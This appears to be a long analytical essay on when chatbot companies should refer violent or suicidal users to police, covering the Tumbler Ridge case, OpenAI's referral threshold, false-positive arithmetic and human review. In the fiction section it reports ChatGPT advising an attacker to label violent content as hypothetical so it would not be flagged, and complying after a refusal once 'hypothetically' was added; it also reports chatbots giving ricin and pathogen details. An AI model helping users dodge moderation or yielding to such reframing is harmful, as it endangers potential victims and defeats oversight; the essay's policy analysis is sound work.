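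Threat assessors therefore look at behaviour as well as words. One warning behaviour is *leakage*, in which a person reveals an intention to attack to a third party, such as a friend or an online group. Others include obtaining a weapon, scouting a place, becoming fixated on a grievance and identifying with earlier attackers. The "pathway to violence" model puts such signs in a rough order, from a grievance through the idea of violence to research, preparation and attack. People can stop at any point, so finding someone on the pathway doesn't mean an attack will follow.

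It isn't clear that a message to a chatbot counts as leakage. Someone who tells a friend has chosen to let another person know, but a chatbot user may think of the chatbot as a diary and write down violent thoughts they would never tell a friend. Lessons drawn from leaks to friends might therefore not apply to chatbot messages.

However, a chat history can give an assessor far more information than a remark to a friend. The accused student had sent ChatGPT more than 6,600 messages in the preceding year, and dozens of his conversations showed loneliness, grievance, an interest in extremist violence or suicidal feelings. A reviewer who saw only the last morning's questions would have seen somebody curious about guns and massacres, and would have missed this history.

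Threat-assessment specialists told Mother Jones (2026) in April that high-risk cases involving chatbots were rising, although only a few attacks had occurred. An analysis published by GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, applied the pathway model and the TCC Stoplight Model to the Tumbler Ridge attacker. It found many warning signs, including a long-standing interest in firearms and in displaying them online. In 2021 her mother recommended the teenager's YouTube channel to friends, saying it would focus on hunting and guns.

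Plenty of harmless teenagers have channels like that. Because the analysis started from a known attacker, it is weak evidence of how accurate the tools are. To measure accuracy, assessors would have to apply the tools to a mixture of attackers and people who showed similar signs but never hurt anyone, without knowing which were which. The analysis also used archived social media, a lawsuit by a victim's family and news reports, most of which OpenAI's reviewers could not have had in June 2025.

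### How OpenAI changed its test

OpenAI "did not identify credible and imminent planning" in the Tumbler Ridge account in June 2025, according to O'Leary's letter to the Canadian government. The word "planning" suggests that reviewers were looking for something like a plan in the messages. The company's public rule that summer also depended on finding an imminent threat to others, according to a September 2025 summary in Mint's *Think twice before typing!*

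By February 2026 OpenAI had made its criteria "more flexible". O'Leary explained that there may be a risk of imminent violence even if a user does not discuss the target, means and timing of planned violence. OpenAI repeated this in its April notice. It kept the phrase "imminent and credible", but reviewers can now apply it with much less evidence in the conversation.

The number of referrals also suggests a real change. Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that in mid-2025 OpenAI typically referred about 15 to 30 cases a year. If its total of more than 200 for the third quarter of 2026 is typical, the annual rate is now above 800, or roughly 27 to 53 times as high. More users and better detection would explain some of the rise but seem unlikely to explain all of it, so the threshold itself has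 probably fallen a long way.

### Would the new test have caught the Tumbler Ridge account?

O'Leary's assurance that OpenAI would now refer the June account came 16 days after the attack and two days after Canadian ministers questioned the company.

Mother Jones' *ChatGPT helped the Tumbler Ridge school shooter focus on guns* (2026) gives some idea of what the account contained. After the ban, the attacker told ChatGPT from her second account that her scenario had been set in a real, well-known shopping mall, with herself as the killer. She also claimed that the scenario had not been real. The magazine relies on anonymous sources and chat material its reporter reviewed, and The Canadian Press' *'Horrifying': Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter's AI chats* (2026) cautions that the report does not disclose its sources.

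If the magazine is right, the June conversations did name a target, so dropping the need for a stated target would have made no difference. The reviewers apparently lacked a date and, above all, a good reason to think that the scenario was more than a fantasy, which is a question of credibility. O'Leary says little about how reviewers now judge credibility, except that experts help with difficult cases.

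Imminence is an even bigger problem for OpenAI's claim. The attack came about eight months after the ban, and at a school rather than a mall. In June 2025 it was not imminent in any ordinary sense. So if the account meets the new test, either OpenAI now counts a danger months away as imminent, or its reviewers would have reported her because they wrongly expected an attack sooner. Reporting her by mistake might have saved lives, but it would be poor evidence that the test works.

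Hindsight makes the claim easy to believe, because once people know that someone became a killer, the warning signs stand out and the innocent explanations look naive. OpenAI could test itself by removing identifying details from the June conversations and mixing the conversations with those of several hundred other accounts that it banned for violent content. Reviewers who didn't know which was which would then decide whom to refer. O'Leary doesn't mention a test of this kind, which would show both whether reviewers chose the June account and how many others they chose with it.

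Several OpenAI employees wanted to report the account in June 2025, before anyone knew what would happen, which is some evidence that a somewhat lower threshold could have caught it without hindsight. The families suing the company go much further in a complaint, quoted by Michigan Public (2026), that calls the attack "an entirely foreseeable result of deliberate design choices". But that allegation is mainly about how OpenAI built ChatGPT, and a company can build a dangerous product without being able to tell which user will become violent.

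Geist (2026), in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, accepts that reporting would have been better in hindsight but argues that OpenAI should be judged on its processes and whether it followed them. This is fair to the reviewers, who had to decide without knowing the outcome. But outsiders can judge the process only if they can see it, which is why Geist also wants companies to publish their standards for escalating cases. OpenAI has not published enough to make this possible. Cheon and colleagues point out that "imminent and credible" describes a degree of risk but does not identify the facts that decide a case.

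O'Leary says that OpenAI brought in experts to refine its criteria "several months ago", apparently before the attack. If the looser criteria were already in force when the attack happened, OpenAI had a banned account on file that met them. She does not say whether OpenAI reviewed its earlier decisions, though doing so might have mattered more than changing the criteria for new cases.

### Should a company wait until the danger is imminent?

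The argument for requiring imminence can be set out in four premises:

1. A mistaken referral can do serious damage that is hard to undo, such as a frightening police visit or an arrest.
2. The further away a feared act is, the less a conversation can tell a reviewer about whether it will happen, because the person has more time to calm down, get help or lose interest.
3. If the danger is not close, there is time to try something milder first.
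4. The damage from a referral is justified only when serious harm is likely and milder steps would come too late.

It follows that a company should refer a user only when the harm is imminent.

The first premise is hard to dispute, and Geist also worries that low standards would expose users to police investigations "or worse". The second is generally true, but not of everyone. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, describes a 16-year-old in Finland who spent months refining a manifesto with a chatbot before a school attack in May 2025.

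The third premise is the weakest. Extra time helps only if somebody uses it and can still see what the person is doing. After banning the Tumbler Ridge attacker, OpenAI did not discover her second account until after the shooting. A company that only bans a user has tried a milder response, but it has also given up its best chance of noticing if the danger grows.

Waiting can also leave no time to act. At Florida State University, the accused student sent his last question about three minutes before the shooting began. Even if reviewers had noticed the change at the start of his final session, they would have had less than three hours to read the flag, understand it and reach the right police force.

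The case for an exception starts from that problem:

1. A referral can prevent an attack only if the police receive it in time to act.
2. Some attackers prepare for months without writing down a date, and the timing may become clear only in the last hours.
3. Concrete preparations, such as obtaining a weapon, take effort and money, so they are better evidence of intent than violent words.
4. A human reviewer can sometimes confirm that the preparations are concrete, that the person intends an attack and that the person could realistically carry it out.

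So a company should be able to refer such a person even when the threat has no date. Cheon and colleagues propose a similar exception for cases where the target or timing is unclear.

This argument depends mostly on its fourth premise. A reviewer sees only a person's claim to have bought a gun. The Florida man who threatened his former girlfriend may have invented his guns. A photograph is better evidence, but many people own guns lawfully. Reviewers will therefore be able to confirm real preparations in only a minority of cases. That is tolerable in a narrow exception. On balance, the exception is better than a strict rule, which requires the company to stay silent about someone who has a weapon and a clear intention but hasn't mentioned a day.

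OpenAI's 2026 criteria are more permissive than this exception. Cheon and colleagues would let a company overlook a missing target or date only if the means and preparations are evident. OpenAI's public wording also allows the means to go unstated, and does not specify what other evidence is then required. OpenAI's unpublished "structured criteria" may specify this.

The narrow exception might not have caught the June account, either. Mother Jones reports that the talk of building and using firearms was in the attacker's second account. Unless the June account also showed real preparations, a rule that caught it would have to be looser than the one Cheon and colleagues defend.

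### Fiction and role-play

A massacre in a novel is severe and may have a date and a named victim, but it is not a credible threat because the writer does not intend to carry it out. However, someone planning an attack can also describe the plan as fiction. According to Mother Jones, ChatGPT advised the Tumbler Ridge attacker to present her violent content as fictional or hypothetical so that OpenAI would not flag it again. In August 2025, ChatGPT refused one of her requests for an attack scenario, then complied when she added the word "hypothetically".

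A reviewer therefore learns little from the label and has to look for real material in the story. Mint reports a case with plenty of such material, which divided OpenAI's staff in 2025. A teenager in Texas spent hours role-playing an attack on his own school with ChatGPT. He uploaded pictures of himself holding a gun, a map of the school and photographs of pupils he wanted to imagine killing. OpenAI's leaders decided not to contact the authorities, and staff know of no violence by him since.

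Under a strict imminence rule this decision was correct, because nothing in the reported details points to a date. Under the exception it looks doubtful. He mapped his own school, when an invented one would have worked just as well for a story, and the gun in the pictures may have been within his reach. But he described what he was doing as fantasising, so a reviewer would have struggled to confirm that he intended to attack. The case is also a useful check on OpenAI's claim about Tumbler Ridge. A reviewer applying a test loose enough to refer the June account would almost certainly refer this teenager too, and he might never have hurt anyone.

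OpenAI did report a pupil in Tennessee whose conversations looked like plans for a real attack on a school. It seems to have decided the two cases differently because it read one as planning and the other as role-play, but a determined user can disguise planning as role-play.

OpenAI has started to adopt ChatGPT restrictions that don't require anyone to decide whether a user is really a novelist. Constantin (2026) reports in *ChatGPT teen safety* that new limits on details of past mass attacks will apply whatever a user's age or reason for asking. OpenAI may also pause an account if ChatGPT ends several of the user's conversations because of a fixation on violence. A reviewer considering a referral still has to judge the user's purpose, because it is the main thing in dispute.

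### Angry venting

Angry people often make threats that sound imminent. "I'm going to kill him when he gets home" contains a severe harm, a target and a time, but the writer may have forgotten about it within hours. Requiring imminence filters out almost none of these messages, because anyone can type "tonight", so reviewers have to rely on credibility to exclude them.

The preparations test works better here, because few people who are merely furious buy a weapon or watch somebody's house. A reviewer can also check whether the angry statements recur over days and become more detailed. The officer who read the Florida man's threats could do this because the file covered two months.

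Some venting will still meet every test. Either rule would have allowed a referral over the messages the Lee County woman allegedly wrote to Claude, even if she was only using it as a diary. A reviewer could not have learned from the conversation alone whether the new gun existed.

### Questions about biological weapons

Threats involving biological weapons could cause extreme harm but usually have no date attached. CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026) describes a Wall Street Journal investigation published on 25 July 2026. The investigation reported that hundreds of users around the world had asked ChatGPT how to make biological weapons or poisons, and that it had given some of them detailed answers. OpenAI banned the accounts but did not notify the authorities.

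OpenAI told the Journal that most of the questions were about poisons, according to *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (Pearl, 2026). Experts later judged some of the answers "deadly accurate". OpenAI says it goes to the police when it identifies an imminent and credible risk, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Other AI Chatbots Answered Pathogen and Poison Queries*. Users sent similar requests to Claude, Gemini and Grok. CybersecAsia notes that some users may only have been testing the systems' limits.

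A Romanian summary of the investigation, *ChatGPT, în centrul unui scandal uriaș*, reports that one user received detailed instructions for making ricin, a highly toxic substance, and then mentioned intending to kill their parents. If so, the conversation contained a severe harm, two identifiable victims, a method and a stated intention. It lacked only a date, which OpenAI's 2026 criteria do not require.

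The accounts disagree about when this happened. Pearl dates the queries to the summer of 2025, when the stricter test applied. The Romanian summary places the conversations in early 2026, by which time OpenAI may already have relaxed its criteria. If the later date is right, the decision not to refer would be hard to reconcile with the company's description of its own test. However, the summary is second-hand and isn't strong enough evidence to settle the date.

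A strict imminence rule would exclude nearly all these users, because making a weapon can take months. One argument for treating them differently is that severity can make up for a low probability. A one-in-10,000 chance of an attack that kills 10,000 people has the same expected death toll as the certain killing of one person. But nobody can estimate the probability of such an attack from a few questions, even roughly. If the imagined disaster is large enough, the same calculation would justify reporting a biology student with an alarming essay topic.

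Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, offer a more disciplined version. They are concerned with when an AI incident needs an international response, rather than with when to call the police, but their reasoning partly carries over. They would act before any harm is confirmed if three conditions hold together:

- There is only a short time in which to intervene.
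- Severe and irreversible harm is likely if nobody acts.
- No single organisation can see both the path to the harm and the harm itself.

Their precedent is the World Health Organization's rule that countries must always report smallpox, however few cases there are.

The third condition fits a chatbot company well, since it sees users' questions but not what they do at home. Most of the banned users don't meet the second, because a question alone does not make an attack likely. The smallpox comparison is also weaker than it looks, because a laboratory can confirm a case of smallpox, while a question about a pathogen could come from almost anyone.

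A special trigger for immediate escalation may also fail. Gomez and colleagues' framework requires immediate escalation when an AI system helps with a biological or chemical weapon. But when they tried the framework on ten incidents, it screened out an alleged ricin plot as needing no international response.

The exception for concrete preparations is a more usable test. Obtaining the materials for a weapon counts as preparation and would normally justify a referral, whereas asking how to make one is only research. Chat logs often won't show whether someone has obtained materials. CybersecAsia reports that AI industry leaders have urged Congress to make suppliers of synthetic DNA and RNA screen orders for dangerous sequences, which could reveal preparations that a chatbot company never sees. Screening these orders would do little to detect preparations involving poisons, which made up most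 of the queries.

Even this exception might not have supported a police report without some sign that the ricin user had obtained materials. The remark about the parents still warranted closer review than an ordinary question about poison. The user reportedly already had the instructions when OpenAI closed the account, so the ban did little to protect the parents.

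## False alarms and the arithmetic of rare events

A company has to apply its threshold to everyone who uses its service, and almost none of those people are planning to kill anybody. Because dangerous users are so rare, even very accurate software produces mostly false alarms. Human reviewers can dismiss most of these false alarms, but they will also dismiss some of the real cases.

### Sensitivity, false positives and predictive value

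A detector's *sensitivity* is the share of dangerous cases it flags, so a detector with a sensitivity of 90% misses one in ten. Its *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless cases it flags. Many studies instead report *specificity*, the share of harmless cases the detector does not flag, so a specificity of 99% means a false-positive rate of 1%.

The *positive predictive value*, or PPV, is the share of flagged cases that are real. Reviewers and police officers need this number most, since they see only people the software has flagged. It is easy to confuse with the false-positive rate, which is the share of harmless users who are flagged. When harmless users far outnumber dangerous ones, almost every flag can be wrong even if the software flags only one harmless user in 1,000. Someone who confuses the two measures may take that rate to mean that 999 flags in 1,000 are right.

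Bayes' rule gives the exact relationship. It needs one more number, the *base rate*, which is the share of all users who are dangerous:

PPV = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [(sensitivity × base rate) + (false-positive rate × (1 − base rate))]

The formula divides the share of all users who are both dangerous and flagged by the share of all users who are flagged, rightly or wrongly.

The rule is easier to use with odds. Dividing the sensitivity by the false-positive rate gives the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more often the detector flags a dangerous user than a harmless one. Multiplying the odds that a user is dangerous by this ratio gives the odds after a flag.

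### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A chatbot has 1 billion users, of whom 1,000 are planning an attack. Its classifier flags 90% of the planners and 0.1% of everyone else. First reviewers send 80% of the flagged planners and 1% of the flagged harmless users to specialists. The specialists select 80% of these planners and 2% of these harmless users, and the company refers the people selected to the police.

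| Stage | Planners remaining | Harmless users remaining | Share who are planners | Planners lost at this stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 1,000 | 999,999,000 | 0.0001% | – |
| After the classifier | 900 | about 1,000,000 | 0.09% | 100 |
| After first review | 720 | 10,000 | 6.7% | 180 |
| After specialist review | 576 | 200 | 74% | 144 |

The odds that a user is a real case start at roughly one to a million. This classifier has a likelihood ratio of 900, which would be extraordinarily good, but multiplying the odds by 900 raises them only to about one to 1,100. To be right half the time without human help, the classifier would have to flag fewer than one harmless user in a million. The first review multiplies the odds by 80 and the specialist review by a further 40, which brings them to almost three to one in favour of a real case.

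About 74% of the people referred to the police are real planners, but 424 of the 1,000 planners (42%) never reach the police. The reviewers dismiss more than three times as many planners as the classifier misses, even though each group of reviewers keeps 80% of the real cases it sees.

The good result also depends on the specialists making different mistakes from the first reviewers. The first reviewers have already misjudged the 10,000 harmless users who reach the specialists, perhaps because those users write unusually convincing fiction. If the same writing misleads the specialists, they might keep 20% of the harmless users instead of 2%. The police would then receive referrals for 2,000 harmless people along with the 576 planners, so only about 22% of the referrals would be real. A second review helps much less if the second reviewer has the same information and training as the first.

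The PPV would also fall to about 22% if the reviewers worked as well as in the table but only 100 users were planning attacks. Nobody knows how many users are planning attacks, so a company could not calculate its PPV in advance even if it had measured the accuracy of its software and reviewers perfectly.

At five minutes each, a million flags would take the first reviewers about 83,000 hours. Over a year, that would occupy around 46 full-time staff, which a large company could afford, but if all the flags arrived in one week, the company would need more than 2,000. Five minutes is also not long to judge somebody's intentions, especially if there are thousands of earlier messages to consider.

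### Alerts in American schools

Thousands of American school districts use monitoring software such as Gaggle and Lightspeed Alert, whose vendors do not disclose their rates of false alerts. *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025), an Associated Press investigation, reports that Gaggle alerted the school district in Lawrence, Kansas, to more than 1,200 incidents in ten months, and that school officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be non-issues. These figures come from a public records request. Homework caused more than 200 of the false alarms. One former pupil said the software had flagged her for editing a friend's college essay because it contained the words "mental health".

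If about a third of alerts are real, Gaggle's alerts are hundreds of times more likely to be real than the invented classifier's. But the base rate is also far higher, because many teenagers are distressed at some point, whereas very few people plan a murder. The standard for "real" is looser too, since an official who talks to a flagged pupil and finds them miserable might reasonably count the alert as real, even if nobody's life was in danger. And because the Lawrence data cover only alerts, they don't show how many pupils in danger the software missed.

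In Polk County, Florida, the school safety programme received nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years. They led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations, about one for every seven alerts, under a state law that allows the authorities to require a mental-health evaluation of someone who poses a risk to themselves or others. A hospitalisation shows only that the authorities thought a child was at risk, so these are not 72 confirmed successes. A lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center told Lurye that a very high number of children remember such examinations as traumatic and damaging.

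In August 2023, a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee was chatting with friends through her school account. They had teased her about her tan and called her Mexican. When one of them asked about her plans for Thursday, she replied, "on Thursday we kill all the Mexico's". Gaggle's software flagged the message, and officers arrested her the same morning. According to her parents' lawsuit, officers interrogated and strip-searched her, and her parents could not talk to her until the next day. A court later ordered eight weeks of house arrest, 20 days at an alternative school and a psychological evaluation.

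Taken alone, the message contains a severe harm, a group of victims and a day, so flagging it for a person to check was correct. The evidence that it was a joke was in the surrounding messages, which a human reader could have understood within a minute. But a Tennessee law passed that year requires schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police immediately, which leaves staff little room to dismiss a flag. Gaggle's chief executive said that the school had not used the software as intended, and that he wished it had treated the episode as a "teachable moment". On his account, the arrest resulted from how the adults handled an ordinary false alarm.

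### How well can software predict suicide?

In Lawrence, school officials decided for themselves which alerts were real. Researchers who study suicide prediction can use a stricter test by comparing each prediction with hospital and death records.

Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, combined the results of 53 studies covering 35 million records and 249,000 suicides or cases of self-harm. In the studies that followed groups of people over time, the algorithms for predicting suicide had a sensitivity of 45% and a specificity of 95%, so they rated more than half of the people who later died as low-risk. With a base rate of 0.7%, the positive predictive value (PPV) was 6%.

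Across outcomes, the pooled likelihood ratios ranged from 6.5 to 9.9, compared with 900 for the invented classifier. Spittal and colleagues then calculated how an algorithm with a ratio of 10 would perform in different populations over a year.

| Who the algorithm screens, and for what | Base rate | PPV |
|---|---|---|
| General population, for suicide | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| People leaving psychiatric hospital, for suicide | 0.5% | 4.8% |
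| People leaving hospital after self-harm, for suicide | 2% | 17% |
| People leaving hospital after self-harm, for further self-harm | 16% | 66% |

The algorithm is equally accurate in every row, so its flags become more reliable only because the event becomes more common. The event is rare among all of a company's users, as in the top row, and more common among a hospital's recent patients, as in the lower rows.

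Predicting *when* someone will die makes the problem harder, because fewer people die in any given week than in a year. *Predicting suicide death among veterans after psychiatric hospitalization using transformer based models* (2025) tested a model that flagged the 5% of discharged patients with the highest predicted risk. Over 180 days, it flagged 45% of the patients who died by suicide, and 1.6% of all those it flagged died by suicide. Over seven days, it flagged 41% of the patients who died by suicide, but only about 0.2% of all those it flagged, or roughly one in 530, died by suicide. A company that requires a threat to be imminent faces the same difficulty, because an imminent attack is rarer than an attack at some unspecified time.

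Some published results look much better. *The use of machine learning on administrative and survey data*, a review of 104 studies, found an average PPV of 41% in the 46 articles that measured it. Its outcomes included suicidal thoughts, which are far more common than suicide. Study design can also raise the PPV, because researchers often compare people who harmed themselves with a similar number who didn't, so about half the sample are real cases. Spittal and colleagues warn that the high PPVs in some of these studies may be due only to that artificial base rate.

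Overall accuracy can be even more misleading. In the worked example, software that never flagged anybody would classify 99.9999% of users correctly but miss every planner. *Developing a risk prediction model for death at first suicide attempt* cites an earlier review of real models, most of which had an overall accuracy of at least 80% but an accuracy of 1% or less in predicting future events.

Spittal and colleagues conclude that the algorithms are too inaccurate for screening or for deciding who gets intensive treatment. However, they judged only three of the 53 studies to be at low risk of bias. Most of the models relied on health records and similar data. An explicit statement in a chat that someone intends to die that night is presumably much stronger evidence than an old diagnosis, so software that reads conversations might do better. But a previous attempt is among the best predictors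 of suicide, and most chatbots have no access to that history, as *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026) points out.

The strongest disagreement is about whether a low PPV matters. Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2024), in *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models*, argue that nobody can call a PPV too low without knowing what will happen to the people flagged. They cite a study of American primary care which found that a safety plan and follow-up phone calls could be cost-effective even if only 0.07% of flagged patients would otherwise die by suicide. For a course of cognitive behavioural therapy, which costs more, the figure was 0.2%. Fazel helped to develop a suicide-risk calculator and so has a stake in the argument, but the point is sound, because a phone call does little harm to someone who didn't need it. The argument gives little support to a company that responds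 by sending the police, because each error then does much more harm.

Some people flagged in error may also need help. Haghish, Laeng and Czajkowski (2023), in *Are false positives in suicide classification models a risk group?*, used longitudinal data on Norwegian adolescents to test whether those whom a model had wrongly classified as having attempted suicide were at higher risk later. They present evidence for calling these cases "true alarms". *Development of an early-warning system for high-risk patients for suicide attempt* also reports that most of its false positives had many strong risk factors. This is a good reason to offer support to people whom the software flags for suicide, even if most of them would have survived without it. It is a much weaker reason to tell the police about someone flagged for violence, who may be unhappy or angry without being dangerous.

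Human experts can't predict suicide reliably either. Saltz and Leibowicz quote Robert Litman, who co-founded the first suicide prevention centre, as saying that of every hundred people at high risk, only three or four will die by suicide over the next couple of years. An expert's judgement that someone is at high risk therefore has a positive predictive value (PPV) of 3% or 4%.

### Does a second check help?

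In the worked example, review turns an almost useless set of flags into a fairly reliable one. *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (Areias, Botelho and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of a second check in practice, though the check was done by another AI model instead of a person.

In their system, a small classifier reads each message along with the conversation so far and labels it safe, self-harm or harm to others. They tuned it to miss as little as possible. A larger model, GPT-5-chat, then checks every flag against written clinical criteria and rejects those raised by figures of speech, academic discussion or accounts of past events that show no current risk. If the larger model confirms the danger, the system instructs the chatbot to respond with concern and, where appropriate, direct the user to a crisis line. They call this escalation, but no staff member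 sees the conversation and nobody contacts the police.

Areias and colleagues tested the classifier with and without the second check on two public collections of messages that people had labelled by hand.

| Test messages | False-positive rate, classifier alone | False-positive rate with check | Sensitivity, classifier alone | Sensitivity with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts written by people (Aegis 2.0) | 10.0% | 1.6% | 88.8% | 87.7% |
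| Reddit posts about mental health (CRADLE Bench) | 7.5% | 5.9% | 89.0% | 88.1% |

On the first collection, the check removed 84% of the false alarms and lost only about one real case in 80. On the Reddit posts, it removed about a fifth of the false alarms, and the margins of error overlap so much that the improvement may be due to chance. The Reddit result is probably the better guide to a real service, since people in distress are likely to write more like Reddit users than like people writing test prompts. A check of this kind can clearly be worth having, but it fell well short of the 99% that the hypothetical first reviewers removed.

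With the check, 98% of the flags on the first collection were correct, but the reported figures suggest that about half the messages in that collection were risky. If the same system scanned a service where one message in 1,000 was risky, then by Bayes' rule about 5% of its flags would be correct.

The main experiment used longer conversations, in which one AI model played a patient and another the chatbot. Five psychologists labelled them without knowing which ones had used the safety system. The system detected 92% of the risky conversations and wrongly flagged 15% of the safe ones. It also raised the estimated chance of a response that the psychologists considered appropriate, from 63% to 89% with GPT-5-chat and from 28% to 88% with Qwen3.5-27B, an openly available model.

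These results measure agreement with psychologists about what a conversation means. The patients were simulated, so there were no later suicides or attacks to check the judgements against. Areias and colleagues acknowledge that real people may also be vaguer and less consistent. Nine of the ten authors work for Sword Health, the digital health company that sponsored the study, and the tenth has received a fee from it as a scientific adviser.

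### Why missed cases are harder to count

A company can count its false alarms, at least roughly, by reviewing the cases it flagged. It has no similar list of the people it missed, because its software never flagged them. The company usually learns about one only after an attack or a death, as OpenAI did with the Tumbler Ridge attacker's second account. Even then, it must be able to connect the person to an account.

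In the worked example, the classifier left about 999 million users unflagged, including 100 planners, so staff would have to read about 10 million accounts to find one. Checking the cases that reviewers dismissed is much more practical, because about one in 5,500 of those dismissed at first review was a planner, as was about one in 69 of those dismissed by specialists. Staff can therefore learn a good deal about reviewers' mistakes by sampling dismissed flags, but nothing about the people the software never flagged.

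Medical researchers have the same difficulty even with good records. *Development of an early-warning system for high-risk patients for suicide attempt* notes that its health records omitted unreported attempts and people who died at their first attempt. If a model misses such a person, the mistake can look like a correct prediction in the records.

Public counts of chatbot harm are even patchier. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, searched a public database for American conversations in which a chatbot encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. They found two for 2024. For 2025 they found 12 entries, representing between 10,014 and 110,025 conversations. Most of the increase must come from a few entries that cover large numbers of people, one of which draws on a statement by OpenAI about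 its users. The 2024 count would probably have been much higher if a company had published a similar figure that year. Mengesha and colleagues warn that missing data is easily mistaken for an absence of harm.

If police visit someone who was planning an attack and that person gives up the idea, no attack happens, and the referral may look like a false alarm. The recorded number of false positives can therefore be too high, while that of false negatives is too low.

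### When false alarms wear down attention

Reviewers will probably be less careful with the last flag than with the first, although the worked example assumes equal care. At five minutes a flag, a reviewer who works eight hours a day reads 96 flags and comes across a real planner about once every 12 working days. Somebody who dismissed every flag without reading it would be right 99.9% of the time, so it is natural for reviewers to start expecting each flag to be false.

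Hospital staff who hear too many false alarms respond more slowly or stop responding, a problem called *alarm fatigue*. Seyedsalehi and Fazel name it as a possible result of low PPVs in suicide prediction but do not measure it, and there seems to be no published study of it among people who review chatbot conversations. The size of the effect is therefore a guess, but it would not have to be large to matter. If tired first reviewers kept 60% of the planners instead of 80%, the company would refer 432 planners to the police instead of 576, and the share it missed would rise from 42% to 57%.

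The company might not notice the extra 144 missed planners, because they would be among the dismissed flags, which nobody was checking. If the reviewers kept dismissing harmless users at the same rate, about 68% of the referrals would still be real, compared with 74% before. Reviewers can also make the opposite mistake and trust the software too much, which would lead them to refer many harmless people.

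One remedy is to raise the software's threshold so that it flags fewer people. Lawrence adjusted Gaggle's settings to reduce false alerts. A higher threshold usually also lowers sensitivity, because some real cases look no worse than harmless ones. In suicide prediction, Spittal and colleagues note that a threshold high enough to keep false positives down can miss most real cases. Raising the threshold is still worth considering if staff can't read all the flags properly, since a flag is little help to a person in danger unless someone reads it carefully.

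The other remedy is to hire more people. Benjamin Boudreaux, who co-wrote a 2023 report on school monitoring for the research organisation RAND, told reporters that more alerts will not improve suicide prevention in a school without enough counsellors. Newsday published his remark in a summary of a joint investigation by the Seattle Times and the Associated Press.

### Does one life saved outweigh the false alarms?

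Someone defending the vendors could argue that saving one life outweighs a great many false alarms. A member of the Lawrence school board came close to this argument in 2024, when she said that "sometimes you have to look at the trade for the greater good". Officials there say the software has detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. Vendors themselves tend to emphasise early help. Lightspeed's chief of staff told Lurye that its software lets understaffed schools "be proactive rather than punitive".

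This reply is partly right. If a false alarm takes ten minutes of a counsellor's time and puts a pupil through an awkward conversation, a school could accept hundreds of them to prevent one death. The Lawrence figures, with about two false alarms for each real one, would then look very good.

But this reply depends on the software saving lives. Newsday reports that no independent study has shown that school monitoring measurably reduces suicide or violence, and that the RAND report found only "scant evidence" of either benefits or risks. The software could still save lives without studies showing it, because suicides and attacks are so rare in any one district that a real benefit would be hard to detect. Counting detected threats can't settle the question either, because friends, parents or teachers might have noticed some of those pupils anyway.

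Some false alarms do lasting damage, so the reply is also wrong to treat them as a nuisance. Two years after her arrest, the Tennessee girl was still terrified of meeting one of the officers. Even an accurate alert can hurt the pupil it was meant to protect. In Durham, North Carolina, an LGBTQ+ advocate said that a Gaggle alert about self-harm had led one pupil's family to find out that the pupil was LGBTQ+. The school board stopped using the software, partly because it feared that pupils would lose trust in adults. Alert systems would not record that loss of trust, which may make a pupil less willing to ask for help in a later crisis.

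False alarms can also lead to deaths more directly, by taking up the time of the people who look for the real cases. Grossman and colleagues found that American police already have this trouble with reports of child abuse images. A vendor who counts only the lives saved by alerts leaves out anyone who died because staff were busy with other alerts.

Finally, the reply includes no limit on how many false alarms are acceptable. In the worked example, it could justify referring 200 harmless people to the police to find 576 planners. It could equally justify skipping human review and referring all one million flagged users, which would find another 324 planners if the police had time to investigate everyone.

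## How human review works and where it fails

Human reviewers can stop most false alarms before they reach the police, but only if they have the time, knowledge and authority to disagree with the software. The people who act on a case also need to know what the reviewers decided, and in a 2025 case in Maryland they did not.

### What a reviewer adds

A classifier measures how closely a message resembles messages it has learned to treat as dangerous. A reviewer can also use the surrounding conversation and the account's history to form a view of what the person was doing when they wrote it and what they intend. The conversation may show that "I'll kill him" is a line for a play, or the history may show that the user has written the same thing after every family argument for a year.

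Software can now do some of this contextual review too. OpenAI's detection tools include reasoning models, and in experiments by Areias and colleagues, an AI model removed many false flags by reading them in context. Humans have a clearer advantage when the deciding fact is outside the conversation. For example, a head teacher may know that a pupil's friend has just died.

With human review, a person can also be held responsible. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets out two conditions for meaningful human control. The first, tracking, is that the system's behaviour responds to human reasons. The second, tracing, is that the behaviour can be traced back to a human who understood it and could have influenced it. A reviewer who looks at one message for ten seconds and clicks "refer" doesn't meet the tracing condition, even if their name is on the file.

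The same work distinguishes people "in the loop", who approve each decision, from people "on the loop", who monitor the system and step in when something looks wrong, and people "over the loop", who only set objectives and review overall performance. A staff member who reads a case before a chatbot company refers the user to the police is in the loop. But nobody approves the software's decision to leave a conversation unflagged, so for nearly all conversations staff are at most over the loop.

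### Real review and rubber stamps

In a rubber-stamp review, a person approves whatever the software or a manager has already decided. The most obvious safeguard is giving reviewers enough time. Giving them enough information matters as much, because a reviewer who sees only the flagged sentence has little more to go on than the classifier had.

Reviewers need training that fits the kind of threat they assess. OpenAI's investigations team at first looked for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and did not search conversations for signs of self-harm or distress, according to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. Exposing a propaganda network takes skill at spotting people who hide what they are doing, which is different from judging whether a person who openly writes about killing means it.

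Reviewers also need the power to overrule both the machine and a manager, and they can have one without the other. OpenAI's 2025 rule, as Gizmodo summarised it, let a reviewer report an imminent threat, but in the Tumbler Ridge case the company's leadership made the decision. The reviewers could dismiss a flag but could not make a referral on their own, though some wanted one.

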